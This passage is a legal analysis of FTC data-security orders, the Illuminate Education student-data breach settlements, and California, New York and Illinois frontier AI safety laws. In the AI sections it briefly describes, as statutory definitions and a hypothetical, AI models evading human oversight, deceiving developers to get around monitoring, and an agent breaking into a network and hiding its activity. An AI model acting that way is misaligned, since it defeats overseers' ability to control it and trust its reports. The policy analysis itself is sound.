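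DealerBuilt's order addresses that criticism. The assessor must identify the documents, tests and interviews behind each finding and explain why they are sufficient. The assessor must also keep its papers for five years and give them to the FTC on request, without claiming legal privilege or trade secrecy. DealerBuilt must tell the assessor every material fact. A senior FTC official can reject the company's choice of assessor "in his sole discretion", and Smith wrote that the agency would withhold approval from assessors who did poor work.

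The company still picks the assessor, so an assessor who wants the next contract has some reason to be lenient. The FTC also receives only the first report automatically and has to ask for the later ones. The new terms should make a careless assessment easier to detect if FTC staff read the papers, but Smith gave no figures on how often earlier assessments had missed problems.

The order also makes a senior manager responsible by requiring her to certify each year that DealerBuilt has met its requirements and that she knows of no material breach that the company has not corrected or disclosed. Smith compared this to sworn certifications in securities law. The comparison is loose in DealerBuilt's case, because the order requires an oath for the compliance report due after one year but doesn't mention one for the yearly certification. The manager may also rely on experts when that is reasonable.

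Smith cited a study to support the change. He said it found that breaches were 35 percent less likely when a company's chief information security officer was part of top management and had access to the board. The passage he quoted makes a narrower claim, about "an IT executive" and *reports* of breaches. Companies that put such an executive in top management may also differ in other ways. The study did not test whether making an executive sign a certificate improves security.

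### Orders in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025 the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans, and its leaders said they were moving away from novel theories under Section 5, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reported that in 2026 the agency withdrew a policy that had required health apps to warn users about breaches. But it continued to enforce data security. It finalized an order against the web host GoDaddy, which the previous leadership had accused in January 2025 of lacking multifactor authentication and threat monitoring despite advertising "award-winning security". It also refused to release the founder of SpyFone, a phone-surveillance company, from an order that followed a breach affecting about 2,200 people.

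In December 2025 the FTC announced settlements with the school software company Illuminate Education and with Illusory Systems, which ran a service for moving digital assets between blockchains. Illusory had released faulty code in June 2022, and hackers began to exploit it just over a month later. They took $186 million, and customers permanently lost about $100 million of it, according to Hunton's *FTC Takes Action Against Illusory Systems Over $186 Million Data Breach*. The proposed order required Illusory to maintain a security program, undergo outside assessments every two years, and return recovered money that customers had not yet received. Both commissioners voted for it (Tilley 2026, *FTC Settlement Requires Tech Company To Return Millions Stolen by Hackers*).

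The new orders last ten years instead of twenty, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders*. A shorter term suits a more specific order, because the security controls named in the order have less time to become obsolete.

The FTC pleaded both unfairness and deception against Illusory and, as Alston & Bird reported, against Illuminate. So the current leadership still treats unreasonable security as an unfair practice, at least when it can also allege a broken promise. Including the GoDaddy case, the FTC filed at least three data-security complaints in 2025. The Atlantic Council study found about two a year, while the R Street Institute's broader count of 89 since 2000 is closer to four a year.

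These were fairly safe cases for the FTC. Illusory had called itself a "security-first" company, so the agency could have sued over that claim alone, and hackers had already caused losses, so the harm was not speculative. The FTC had learned the value of identifying a victim from its suit against D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras. In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim in that suit because the agency had not identified "a single incident" in which anyone had accessed or misused a consumer's data (quoted in Sperry).

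## Illuminate Education: the states and the FTC settle the same breach

Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to track grades, attendance, discipline and special-education needs. Hackers stole student records from the company in the winter of 2021–22. California, New York and Connecticut announced settlements with Illuminate on 6 November 2025, and the FTC announced its own less than a month later. All four enforcers accused Illuminate of failing to take reasonable security measures, so the case lets us compare directly how state attorneys general and the FTC interpret that phrase. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

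### An old key and 44 unread warnings

Illuminate kept student data on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing platform. Its staff logged in with access keys, pairs of codes that work like a user name and password. According to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement signed jointly with the state's education department, attackers tried five stolen pairs of keys over two days in late December 2021. The fifth pair belonged to an employee who had left years earlier, and it gave them access to the part of the network that held the student databases.

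By 8 January the attackers had copied hundreds of database backups, which Illuminate had not encrypted. An Amazon threat-detection tool flagged 44 suspicious events in the first week, but nobody at Illuminate looked at them. The tool could not alert staff by itself, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and Illuminate had not added one that could. The company noticed the attack only when the attackers began deleting its files and its websites went down.

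Illuminate told schools about the breach in March and April 2022. In 2023, under new owners, it found more stolen records, which raised the New York total from about 1.1 million students to 1.7 million. The FTC put the national total at 10.1 million. Illuminate never worked out how the attackers got the keys. The company's source code, which it kept in an online repository, had at some point contained three of the five key pairs.

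A security vendor warned Illuminate in January 2020 and February 2021 that it had many inactive accounts and passwords that never expired, and rated the risk as high. The FTC cited the first warning, given almost two years before the breach, as notice of weaknesses in the company's network. New York was more careful, specifying that the vendor had examined an internal server, not the cloud system that the attackers entered. Illuminate therefore may not have known about the old key, but it had good reason to check whether former employees still had access elsewhere.

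### What Illuminate promised schools

Government Technology reported that Illuminate's privacy policy included the line "We protect your data like it's our own". In 2016 the company signed the Student Privacy Pledge, a public commitment written by the Future of Privacy Forum, an advocacy group. Signatories promised a comprehensive security program "reasonably designed" to protect student information. The FTC had used almost the same vague wording in its orders against BJ's and LabMD.

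The company's contracts with New York school districts were much more precise. Illuminate had agreed to encrypt student data, close the accounts of departing employees automatically, keep login details out of its code, and return or destroy the data when a contract ended. New York found that it had broken each of these promises, although the finding on destruction covered at least three districts, not all of them. A judge could check promises like these without hearing experts on what is reasonable. They would also have made it hard for Illuminate to argue that it lacked fair notice, because it had signed the contracts.

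### Four enforcers, different laws

The FTC used Section 5, as it had since Eli Lilly. *Illuminate Education, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) sets out one unfairness count and two deception counts. The deception counts concern the company's promises of reasonable security and timely breach notice. The analysis lists seven failures, including plain-text storage, weak access controls and no incident response plan. As in CardSystems, the FTC alleged that the missing measures were inexpensive and readily available.

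The states could rely on laws that specifically address data security or student privacy. California has a general statute requiring reasonable security and another for companies that handle schoolchildren's data. New York relied on its education law, which requires contractors to encrypt student data, and on its ban on deceptive practices. Connecticut's student-privacy law requires security that meets or exceeds industry standards, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). A company under that law has to consider what other firms do, whereas deciding what is "reasonable" also involves weighing cost and risk. Bloomberg Government's *California, NY, Connecticut Join in Student Privacy Enforcement* (2025) describes the settlement as the first of its kind under the California and Connecticut student-data laws.

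The enforcers largely agreed on the facts. California, New York and the FTC all alleged weak access controls and poor monitoring, and Connecticut also complained about monitoring. New York and the FTC objected to the lack of encryption, which was not among the three main failures California listed. Only California complained that the backups were in the same part of the network as the live databases, so one intruder could delete both.

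### The terms compared

Illuminate paid $3.25 million to California, $1.7 million to New York and $150,000 to Connecticut, a total of $5.1 million. It paid the FTC nothing, which is usual in a company's first case. Based on Connecticut's figures for affected students, California and New York each got about a dollar per student and Connecticut got about five dollars. California's student count is uncertain, because Connecticut's announcement lists it as 3 million but also quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying "more than 434,000".

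The table compares the technical terms in the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the California Attorney General's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* and the New York settlement.

| Subject | FTC | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending former staff's access | Within 30 days | Within 24 hours | "Promptly" |
| Multifactor authentication | For all staff and contractors reaching stored student data; must resist phishing | For all remote access, or "reasonably equivalent technology" | Not named |
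| Encryption of stored data | Databases that hold student data | "As reasonable and appropriate" | Required, by a method suited to the data |
| Backups | No separate rule | On a different network segment from the live databases | No separate security rule |
| Known weaknesses | Scan every four months | Scan, with no interval given | Fix serious ones within 30 days |
| Penetration tests | Every year | Every year | Not named |
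| Outside assessments | Every two years for ten years | Yearly for five years, after a first one at 180 days | Four yearly reports |

Marashlian's law-firm article *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* presents the federal and state settlements as two approaches to enforcement. They differ clearly on money, but the contrast is much less clear on technical detail. The states set tighter deadlines for removing old accounts and fixing serious flaws, while the FTC was stricter about encryption, scanning and multifactor authentication. The FTC also ruled out text-message codes for multifactor authentication.

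Each enforcer tended to set the most precise terms for the failures it had emphasized. California, which had complained about the backups and the former employee's account, set a firm rule for each. New York, which had found slow repairs and keys written into source code, set a deadline for repairs and told Illuminate to remove login details from its code "wherever feasible". This is roughly the kind of order the Eleventh Circuit had suggested in LabMD.

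California's judgment would be harder to enforce on encryption than the FTC's order, because experts could disagree about whether encrypting a particular database was "reasonable and appropriate". The FTC would only need to show that the database was unencrypted. Illuminate also agreed that the FTC may use the complaint to interpret the order, which gives the agency some help with the order's vaguer terms.

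The settlements also differ on who decides whether a substitute is good enough. In New York, Illuminate's head of security can approve an equivalent to some requirements, with written reasons. The FTC must itself approve a substitute for multifactor authentication. California's settlement allows "reasonably equivalent" technology in many places without naming anyone to judge it, so a dispute would go to the court.

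New York also required Illuminate to follow Amazon's published advice on access keys where feasible. The requirement can change as Amazon updates its advice, without a new settlement, but this gives a private company some control over Illuminate's legal duties. New York's order also requires Illuminate to replace its keys regularly. The FTC stopped faulting companies for not changing passwords, but replacing keys is less of a burden because programs use them and nobody has to remember them. If Illuminate had replaced its keys on schedule, a key issued to someone who left in 2017 would have been useless by 2021.

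The state settlements become less specific over time. California's detailed controls expire after seven years, but the injunction's general duty to keep safeguards "appropriate" to the company's size and data is permanent. By 2033 Illuminate could therefore be under an order much like the one the Eleventh Circuit struck down. In New York the whole security program expires after seven years, leaving mainly a duty to obey existing law. The FTC's order ends after ten years.

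Of the three settlements in the table, only the FTC's changed in response to public comments. The proposed order let Illuminate keep data held "in connection with" its services. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that this could cover almost anything, including advertising, and asked for a limit on collection as well as deletion. In June 2026 the FTC issued a final order that lets Illuminate keep only data "reasonably necessary" for the service and restricts collection too. The FTC did not accept EPIC's argument that schools should be unable to override those limits by telling Illuminate to keep data. The final order is stronger than the proposed one, although its new limit depends on how "reasonably" is interpreted.

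Illuminate now has to satisfy all of these terms at once, so the strictest term will probably become its practice everywhere. It could revoke former employees' access within 24 hours on systems that hold Californian records and within 30 days elsewhere, but running two procedures on a shared network would be pointless. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, seemed to expect a nationwide effect when she said the settlements would protect students "across the country".

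### How states define reasonable security in advance

A settlement specifies what a company should have done, but only after a breach. States have tried several ways of telling companies earlier, and some would have helped Illuminate more than others.

The California statute, Civil Code section 1798.81.5, is the least specific. It requires "reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information". New York's SHIELD Act of 2019 adds examples, such as testing safeguards regularly, training employees and disposing of data that a business no longer needs. New York investigated the vision-benefits company EyeMed partly under that act, according to the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. It did not use the act against Illuminate, probably because the act defined private information mainly around items such as Social Security and account numbers, not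 school records.

Massachusetts put its requirements in a regulation, in force since 2010. A business holding residents' personal information must have a written security program, must not rely on vendors' default passwords and must stop former employees from accessing the records. It must also encrypt personal information on laptops and when sending it over public networks. BJ's and Wyndham would have learned from the regulation not to rely on default passwords. Illuminate would have learned to cut off its former employee's access, but not necessarily to encrypt its backups, because they were in cloud storage. The Massachusetts definition of personal information is also narrow, so the regulation would not have covered most of what the hackers took.

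In the *California Data Breach Report* (2016), Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, tried to add detail to the state's general statute by adopting twenty security controls published by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS). She called them a minimum and wrote that failing to implement every control that applies to an organization "constitutes a lack of reasonable security". The controls included disabling accounts when people leave, reviewing activity logs and keeping a backup that an intruder in the main system cannot easily reach. California later accused Illuminate of failures in all three areas, so a company that had followed the report would have avoided most of the complaint.

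Yet California did not cite the report or the CIS controls when it sued Illuminate. An attorney general's report is not binding, and a judge could find a company reasonably secure even if it lacked one of the controls. The CIS has since reorganized its list into eighteen controls, so a company also has to guess which version the state would apply.

Ohio uses some of the same standards as a defence, whereas in California a missing control counts against a company. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued over a breach can defend itself by showing that its written security program "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework, such as the CIS controls or those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law does not make any framework compulsory.

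The defence applies to private tort claims, not to consumer-protection suits by the attorney general, so it would not have blocked a suit like those the three states settled. The phrase "reasonably conforms" is also open to dispute. In April 2022, three months after the breach, Illuminate's security vendor gave the company an A- overall while reporting several high-risk weaknesses. A company could easily present such a grade as evidence of conformity, and an opponent could cite the weaknesses.

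States also set expectations together through multistate settlements, in which a few offices usually lead the investigation and others join the settlement. In 2017, after hackers stole its customers' card data, Target settled with 47 states and the District of Columbia for $18.5 million and agreed to keep card data separate from the rest of its network. Blackbaud, a software company whose clients include schools, paid $49.5 million to 49 states and the District in 2023. The next year, according to Government Technology's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention*, the FTC ordered Blackbaud to delete unnecessary data and improve its security. The FTC collected no penalty. Illuminate likewise paid the states but not the FTC, though only three states took part and each wrote its own terms.

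### Attorneys general as policymakers

The law professor Danielle Citron studied this work in *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016), using interviews with attorneys general and their staff and documents obtained through public-records requests. She found that besides enforcing existing rules, the offices advised companies informally, published guidance, pressed for new laws and used settlements to spread practices they favoured, often before federal agencies acted. Some offices specialized and so developed expertise that others could borrow.

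Citron also criticized them for relying too much on informal agreements, which do not influence other companies the way law does, and for rarely publishing letters that explain why they closed an investigation. Such letters would show companies what security is good enough, which neither the FTC's complaints nor the Illuminate settlements do. The settlements list failures and remedies, but a school-software company with better access controls and the same unencrypted backups cannot tell from them whether California would have sued.

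*The Duty of Data Security* (2019), by the law professor William McGeveran, compares federal and state requirements with private standards and concludes that they converge on one duty rather than leaving companies with a confusing patchwork. A company must assess its risks, run a security program suited to them and avoid practices that experts widely recognize as bad. McGeveran thinks companies can work with this standard, as they do with reasonableness standards in other areas of law.

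The Illuminate settlements mostly support him. Each of the three in the table requires a risk assessment, a documented program, access controls, monitoring and outside review. The deadlines differ, but no company could read any of the settlements as allowing former employees to keep their access. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the three states investigated together and all the enforcers were responding to the same breach. They may also have copied from one another's earlier orders. Copying is as useful as independent agreement for predicting what an enforcer will demand, but it does not show that the measures are worth their cost.

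### Objections to enforcement by the states

One objection is that protection depends on where people live. By Connecticut's figures, the three states account for about 4.7 million of the 10.1 million students in the FTC's total, so more than half lived in states that took no part in the settlement. Large state offices such as California's can staff a privacy unit, while smaller ones may have no lawyer who specializes in data security. States reduce this problem when they share the work in multistate investigations. Students in other states benefit if Illuminate applies the strictest terms across its whole network, and the FTC's order covers them directly. But their states received no money and have no order of their own to enforce.

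Critics also worry that political ambition influences which cases attorneys general bring. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general later run for governor or senator. An elected lawyer has reason to prefer a large breach involving children to a dull case that would clarify the law. Defenders reply that voters can remove an attorney general who brings bad cases, but not an FTC commissioner. These settlements came almost four years after the breach, and Connecticut had brought no earlier action under the student-privacy law it passed in 2016. Those delays are easier to explain by a shortage of staff than by a search for publicity, although they do not rule out political motives in the choice of case.

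The lack of court review is the more serious problem. By 20 November 2025, a judge had granted California's unopposed request to enter the agreed judgment, according to Mealey's *$3.25 Million Settlement, Injunctive Relief Approved In Student Data Breach Case* (2025). The judgment records that nobody presented evidence and that the court decided no issue of fact or law. New York's settlement is an agreement with the state. It bars Illuminate from publicly denying the findings, except when defending itself in litigation, so outsiders are unlikely to hear the company's side.

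California, for example, treated Illuminate as a "provider of health care" because the company's software stored information about students' disabilities, such as a code for a traumatic brain injury. WSGR Data Advisor's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025) notes that the state's medical-privacy law can cover software businesses that meet certain criteria. Illuminate might have argued that its product was for running schools, not managing anyone's health. No judge considered the question, but other school-software companies now have to plan as if California were right.

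The states have a better answer than the FTC to Becker's objection that the legislature never chose the policy. California's legislature passed a law requiring reasonable security, and New York's required encryption of student data, so their attorneys general are enforcing duties that legislators chose. A company that disagrees with an attorney general's reading of the law can also refuse to settle and ask a court to decide.

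Few companies will take that risk when the state can seek penalties for a first violation. If a court had counted each of 3 million students as a separate violation, the maximum penalty under California's Unfair Competition Law would have been $7.5 billion, before any penalties under the medical-privacy and advertising laws. A judge would be very unlikely to impose anything close to that, but Illuminate could settle for $3.25 million.

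## The California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws

When California and New York settled with Illuminate, they could rely on laws that required reasonable security or encryption. Their frontier AI laws, like the one in Illinois, contain no comparable duty to have reasonable safeguards against catastrophe. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, to be truthful about it, and to report serious incidents. A developer that breaks its plan can owe up to $1 million, but it decides most of what the plan contains.

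The legislatures of California and New York had first passed bills that went further.

### Two bills that required reasonable care

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, judges would have had to consider the quality of its written safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer that followed its own protocol could therefore still have lost in court if the protocol was much weaker than its competitors'.

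Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Any vagueness in the term "reasonable care" was not his main objection.

New York's legislature passed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm but, as an article on JD Supra noted, left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulation or litigation. Judges would have found the phrase hard to apply. In the tractor case, the FTC could compare a known accident rate with the price of a warning, but there is no accident rate for a new model that might help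 someone make a pathogen. The only sure precaution may be to withhold a product that millions of people find useful.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to change it. She complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Rather than answer her complaint by spelling out which risks were unreasonable, legislators repealed the original text, including the ban, and substituted a law much like California's. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Many summaries of RAISE still describe the December version.

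### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois later copied most of it almost word for word.

Most of the duties fall on a large frontier developer, meaning one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The enacted text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which it explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten topics, including:

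- the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations it applies, and how it reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house;
- its use of outside evaluators;
- the security of its unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds;
- its management of risks from its own use of models, such as a model getting around human oversight.

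A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

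The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. SB 53 does not set the thresholds, specify any mitigation or limit the risk that may remain after mitigation. A developer that invites outside evaluators only when its own staff think they would be useful can describe its approach by saying so.

California's attorney general could try to argue that the act's definitions set a minimum standard. The act defines a framework as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". A document that only stated good intentions would give no way to manage or mitigate risks, so a judge could reasonably refuse to call it a framework, especially since the legislature told courts to construe the act liberally. This argument should work against a sham, but it would not work well against a genuine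 plan that is weaker than the attorney general would like.

California's legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and New York's legislature included nearly the same sentence. Findings can help a judge interpret an unclear provision, but they impose no duties, and neither state made a lack of due care punishable.

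### A duty that the developer writes

Like the FTC's deception cases, the duty to follow a framework holds a company to its own statements. But a company could usually avoid a deception claim by promising nothing, whereas a large frontier developer must make commitments on all ten topics. The attorney general also does not need to show that a broken commitment misled anyone.

This should make fair notice a weak defence when the commitment is precise. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to having outside evaluators test every new model before release. If the developer releases a model in March and the evaluators first see it in April, the attorney general can prove the violation with those two dates. Illuminate's contracts with New York schools were similarly precise.

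If a second developer promises only "appropriate" testing and releases a model after very little, the attorney general has to argue about what was appropriate, probably with an expert on each side. Eli Lilly's vague privacy promise left the FTC in a similar position. California removed the reasonableness standard from the statute, but a developer can reintroduce it by using a word like "appropriate" in its framework.

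A developer has good reason to keep its commitments vague, because precise ones are easier to break. A developer that specifies outside tests could owe $1 million for missing one, while a developer with a vaguer commitment could skip outside testing altogether and have a respectable defence. The law therefore puts the most legal risk on the developer that promises the most. Publication partly offsets this, since customers, journalists and the company's own staff can compare frameworks and notice which ones are evasive. It is uncertain whether embarrassment is enough to keep frameworks specific.

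A developer can also lower its commitments. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but SB 53 does not require the justification to be a good one. A company that cannot finish a safeguard before a launch could remove it from its framework and then launch. It is unclear whether a change takes effect when the company adopts it or when the company publishes it. If it takes effect on adoption, the public could learn about the weaker standard a month after the launch. The attorney general could argue that the developer must comply with its published framework, which seems the better reading.

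SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements but none for failing to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly forgets to run a promised test has still violated the law. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

### Counting violations

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

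How a court counts violations could matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. Each day that a company continues to violate an FTC order counts as a separate violation. SB 53 has no such provision. If a developer promises to monitor a model and leaves it unmonitored for 100 days, a court could find one violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or 100 violations, with penalties of up to $100 million in total. New York and Illinois raise the maximum to $3 million for later violations, but their laws also do not settle how to count violations of a framework.

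SB 53 provides for penalties, not for orders governing a developer's future conduct. A case that seeks only a penalty therefore avoids the problem that defeated the FTC in LabMD, where the order was too vague to enforce. If the attorney general wants a court to change how a developer works, another law will be needed. SB 53 preserves existing remedies, and California's Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions against unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could probably support one. The injunction would have to be clear enough to enforce. An order to "comply with its framework" would be only as precise as the framework, so a vague framework would make the order about as vague as the one in LabMD.

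### Misleading statements made in good faith

All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. The ban exempts statements "made in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances". California's legislators added that exception in the same round of amendments that cut the maximum penalty.

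The exception makes these laws more forgiving than Section 5, under which the FTC can prove deception without showing that the company knew its claim was false. Suppose a developer announces that its filters block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, relying on a test later found to contain a programming error. If the statement is false but the developer had no reason to doubt the test, it has not broken the state laws. If two of its engineers had already reported the error, the executive who made the statement might still have believed it, but the company would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable, and the exception requires both.

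This is where reasonableness matters most in the enacted laws. Judges know how to apply it because they often decide whether someone had adequate grounds for a claim, and they don't have to decide how good the filters should have been.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, publish basic information about new models, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty provisions in all three states cover only *large* frontier developers. A company with revenue below $500 million that trains a frontier model could therefore break these duties without owing the $1 million penalty. A state could still sue it under general consumer-protection law, since the frontier laws leave other remedies in place.

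### Which incidents a developer must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

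The law does not clearly cover an expensive incident that falls short of a catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into a company's network and did $20 million of damage without hurting anyone, that would be far below the $1 billion in the definition. A state could argue that the harm resulted from a catastrophic risk, because the same agent might have done much worse. The developer would answer that such a risk has materialized only when catastrophic harm occurs. The developer's reading seems more natural, but no court has considered it.

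The fourth category does not require a victim, so it could cover the same break-in if the agent had also hidden its activity from its developer. The developer, which has the most to lose from a report, would then have to judge whether the deception showed a *materially* increased risk of catastrophe.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Those 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it cannot easily delay its report by investigating longer. In all three states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

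### New York's final act

The final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same ten framework topics as SB 53, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York could therefore challenge a framework that promised only appropriate testing more easily than California could, because it could argue that the framework lacked detail without proving that the testing was poor.

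New York also has a regulator that can specify how much detail is enough. The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, and lets the office write rules to implement the act. The department has made general duties specific before, in the cybersecurity regulation that the FTC borrowed from when it revised the Safeguards Rule.

But the office probably cannot require particular safeguards. The legislature authorized it to implement the act's provisions and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". That would cover a rule specifying what a framework must disclose about outside testing, but a rule requiring outside testing would be difficult to justify because the act itself does not require any. The office could still have considerable influence through disclosure. If every developer had to publish its test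 results in a common format, a judge could more easily see which developers had broken their commitments, and legislators could see which commitments were weak.

A separate bill in the New York State Senate would require the office to review regulations every year and update them to reflect new science and incidents and to close gaps. The bill shows that some legislators want more than the final act provides.

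New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and must be renewed every two years. This is the closest New York comes to a licence, but the developer does not have to show that any model is safe. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a statement is missing or false. The attorney general has to sue for the larger penalties.

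### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it does not require large developers to have a framework or an audit until 2028.

From then on, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins found no similar requirement in California or New York. Capitol News Illinois reported that New York requires a single audit once a developer becomes large enough, but the final New York act contains no audit requirement.

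The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Since that section includes the duty to follow the framework, the auditor must compare what the company did with what it promised. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the promised safeguards were good enough, so a developer that made very modest commitments and kept them all could receive a perfect report.

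The rules on independence address part of what Megan Gray criticized in the FTC's assessments. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings, and the auditor must have access to unredacted documents. But the developer still chooses the auditor and doesn't need the state's approval, whereas DealerBuilt's order requires the FTC to approve the company's choice. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but there is much less agreement on how to check that a developer evaluated a model as promised.

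A favourable audit does not give the developer a safe harbour like Wyndham's, so the Illinois attorney general can still sue a developer whose auditor found nothing wrong. An unfavourable audit could be very useful to the state, because the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and any material deviations the auditor lists are possible violations. A company would probably use one framework for all three states, in which case officials in California and New York could consult the same list.

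Illinois gives no agency a general power to write rules on frameworks, but its emergency-management agency can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute. The substitute must be roughly as demanding as the Illinois act, or more so, and must require independent audits. A developer that follows it counts as complying with the whole act. California and New York allow a federal substitute only for incident reports.

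### Where each law leaves its content open

The table lists the main duties that are in force or due to take effect. Where a law lets a developer use its own terms, any vagueness in those terms makes the duty vague too.

| Duty | Open words | Who may add detail | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: publish a framework and follow it | "Approaches", "material modification", the developer's own terms | The developer | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
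| New York: the same, from 2027 | "In detail", the developer's own terms | The developer; the financial services office, by rule | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| Illinois: the same, from 2028 | "Approaches", the developer's own terms | The developer; the state, by accepting a federal substitute | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| All three: make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | "Materially", "good faith", "reasonable under the circumstances" | Mainly the courts | As above | Attorney general |
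| California: report incidents within 15 days | "Materially increased" risk | The emergency services office, by accepting a federal substitute | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York and Illinois: report incidents within 72 hours | "Materially increased" risk, "reasonable belief" | New York's office, by rule; either state, by accepting a federal substitute | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
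| Illinois: obtain a yearly audit, from 2028 | "Best practices", "demonstrated competence" | Mainly the auditing profession | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| New York and Illinois: file ownership and contact details | Very few | The state agency that receives them | $1,000 a day | The same agency |

Only the two abandoned bills would have let a court decide whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable. In the enacted laws, "reasonable" applies to matters such as a developer's grounds for a statement or its belief that an incident has happened. Even the provision on model weights, which comes closest to ordinary data security, only requires a developer to describe its cybersecurity practices and follow them.

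This makes the frontier laws easier to enforce than Section 5 against a developer with a precise framework, but of little use against one with a weak framework. There is a case for accepting that trade-off, because experts still disagree about which safeguards work on frontier models, whereas they could tell Wyndham in 2008 that it needed a firewall. A legislature that picked safeguards in 2025 might have chosen as badly as the FTC did with regular password changes. Publication at least produces a record of what developers try. But a developer can comply fully and still be careless, which SB 1047 would not have allowed.

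### California's laws on outside verification

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent evaluation. SB 813 sets out how third-party verification organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for assessing AI safety risks (press release from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

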